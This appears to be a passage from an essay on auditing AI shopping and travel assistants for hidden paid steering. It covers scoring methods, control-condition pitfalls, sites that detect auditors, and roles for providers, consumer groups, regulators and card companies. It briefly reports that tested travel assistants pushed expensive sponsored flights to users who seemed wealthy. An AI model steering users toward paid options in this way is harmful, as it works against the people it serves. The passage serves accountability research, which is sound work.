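Burnat and Davidson would group presentations that mean the same thing and give each one the highest score in its group. They call the result a *semantic envelope*. Both versions of the paid slot would then score 0.85. With this scoring, the share of harmful presentations on a site is at most *M*/α, where *M* is the site's average score and α is the lowest score that any group of harmful presentations receives. A site that passes with an average of 0.20 can therefore fill at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, of its listings with paid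 slots. Without the grouping, the limit would be 0.20/0.10, or 200%, which rules out nothing.

The scores of 0.85 and 0.10 come from Burnat and Davidson's invented catalogue, and they tested the method only on synthetic examples. The method works only for presentations the auditor has listed in advance, so a site would have a strong reason to invent a new one. The guarantee includes an allowance for labelling mistakes, because a site could concentrate on the few presentations the auditor had misclassified.

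Platforms could also hide steering in the control condition. Deleting the sponsored slot gives a neutral control only if the remaining results are neutral. If the site has moved its paid preferences into the ordinary ranking, C may still come first, and Δ, the drop in success caused by steering, will look small. Shuffling the whole list, as ACES does, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the site's order, but it can't reveal that the site left B out of the results.

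A site might also behave differently when it detects an auditor. Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a website can recognise a test more easily than a car can. It could switch off promotion for an account that makes the same search 200 times. Auditors can reduce this risk by using many ordinary-looking accounts and spreading the requests over time. They should also vary the user's apparent wealth, since the travel assistants that Wu and colleagues tested recommended expensive sponsored flights more often to users who seemed rich.

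### Who could run the audits

Providers are in the best position to run these experiments because they have the logs, know when a model changes, and could randomly shuffle results for a small share of real errands. But a provider that earns money from bookings has a reason not to look closely, and outsiders would have to trust its findings.

Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent evaluators publish *choice profiles*, which show how strongly each assistant responds to position, price, ratings, tags and endorsements. A buyer could then avoid an assistant that favours products in the top row, and anyone could compare a new version with the old one. Sellers would also learn which tactics work on each assistant. Large sellers can learn this from their own tests, so publication would probably help users and small sellers more than large ones.

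Consumer organisations have less access but fewer conflicts of interest. They can send hundreds of requests through the public app and compare the results with prices they collect separately. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* describes work with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on "loyalty by design", early principles for how AI agents should disclose incentives and manage conflicts of interest. The principles also call for judging agents by measurable results for consumers, which would require tests of this kind. But consumer organisations can't see a provider's logs, and a ban like United's could prevent them from testing complete bookings.

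Regulators could require a site to reveal who paid for each position in its rankings, which would show whose interest the position served. Burnat and Davidson report that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test changes to recommender systems. The proposal concerns harmful content, not shopping, so a regulator would need separate powers to examine how a travel site ranks flights for assistants.

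Card companies could contribute evidence that others lack. American Express says it will verify an AI agent's identity when the agent makes a purchase, so the company will be able to tell agents' purchases from people's. If users of one assistant disputed an unusual number of charges from one seller, an auditor would know to investigate that assistant and seller first. But many users of a captured assistant would never dispute a charge, because they wouldn't know they had overpaid.
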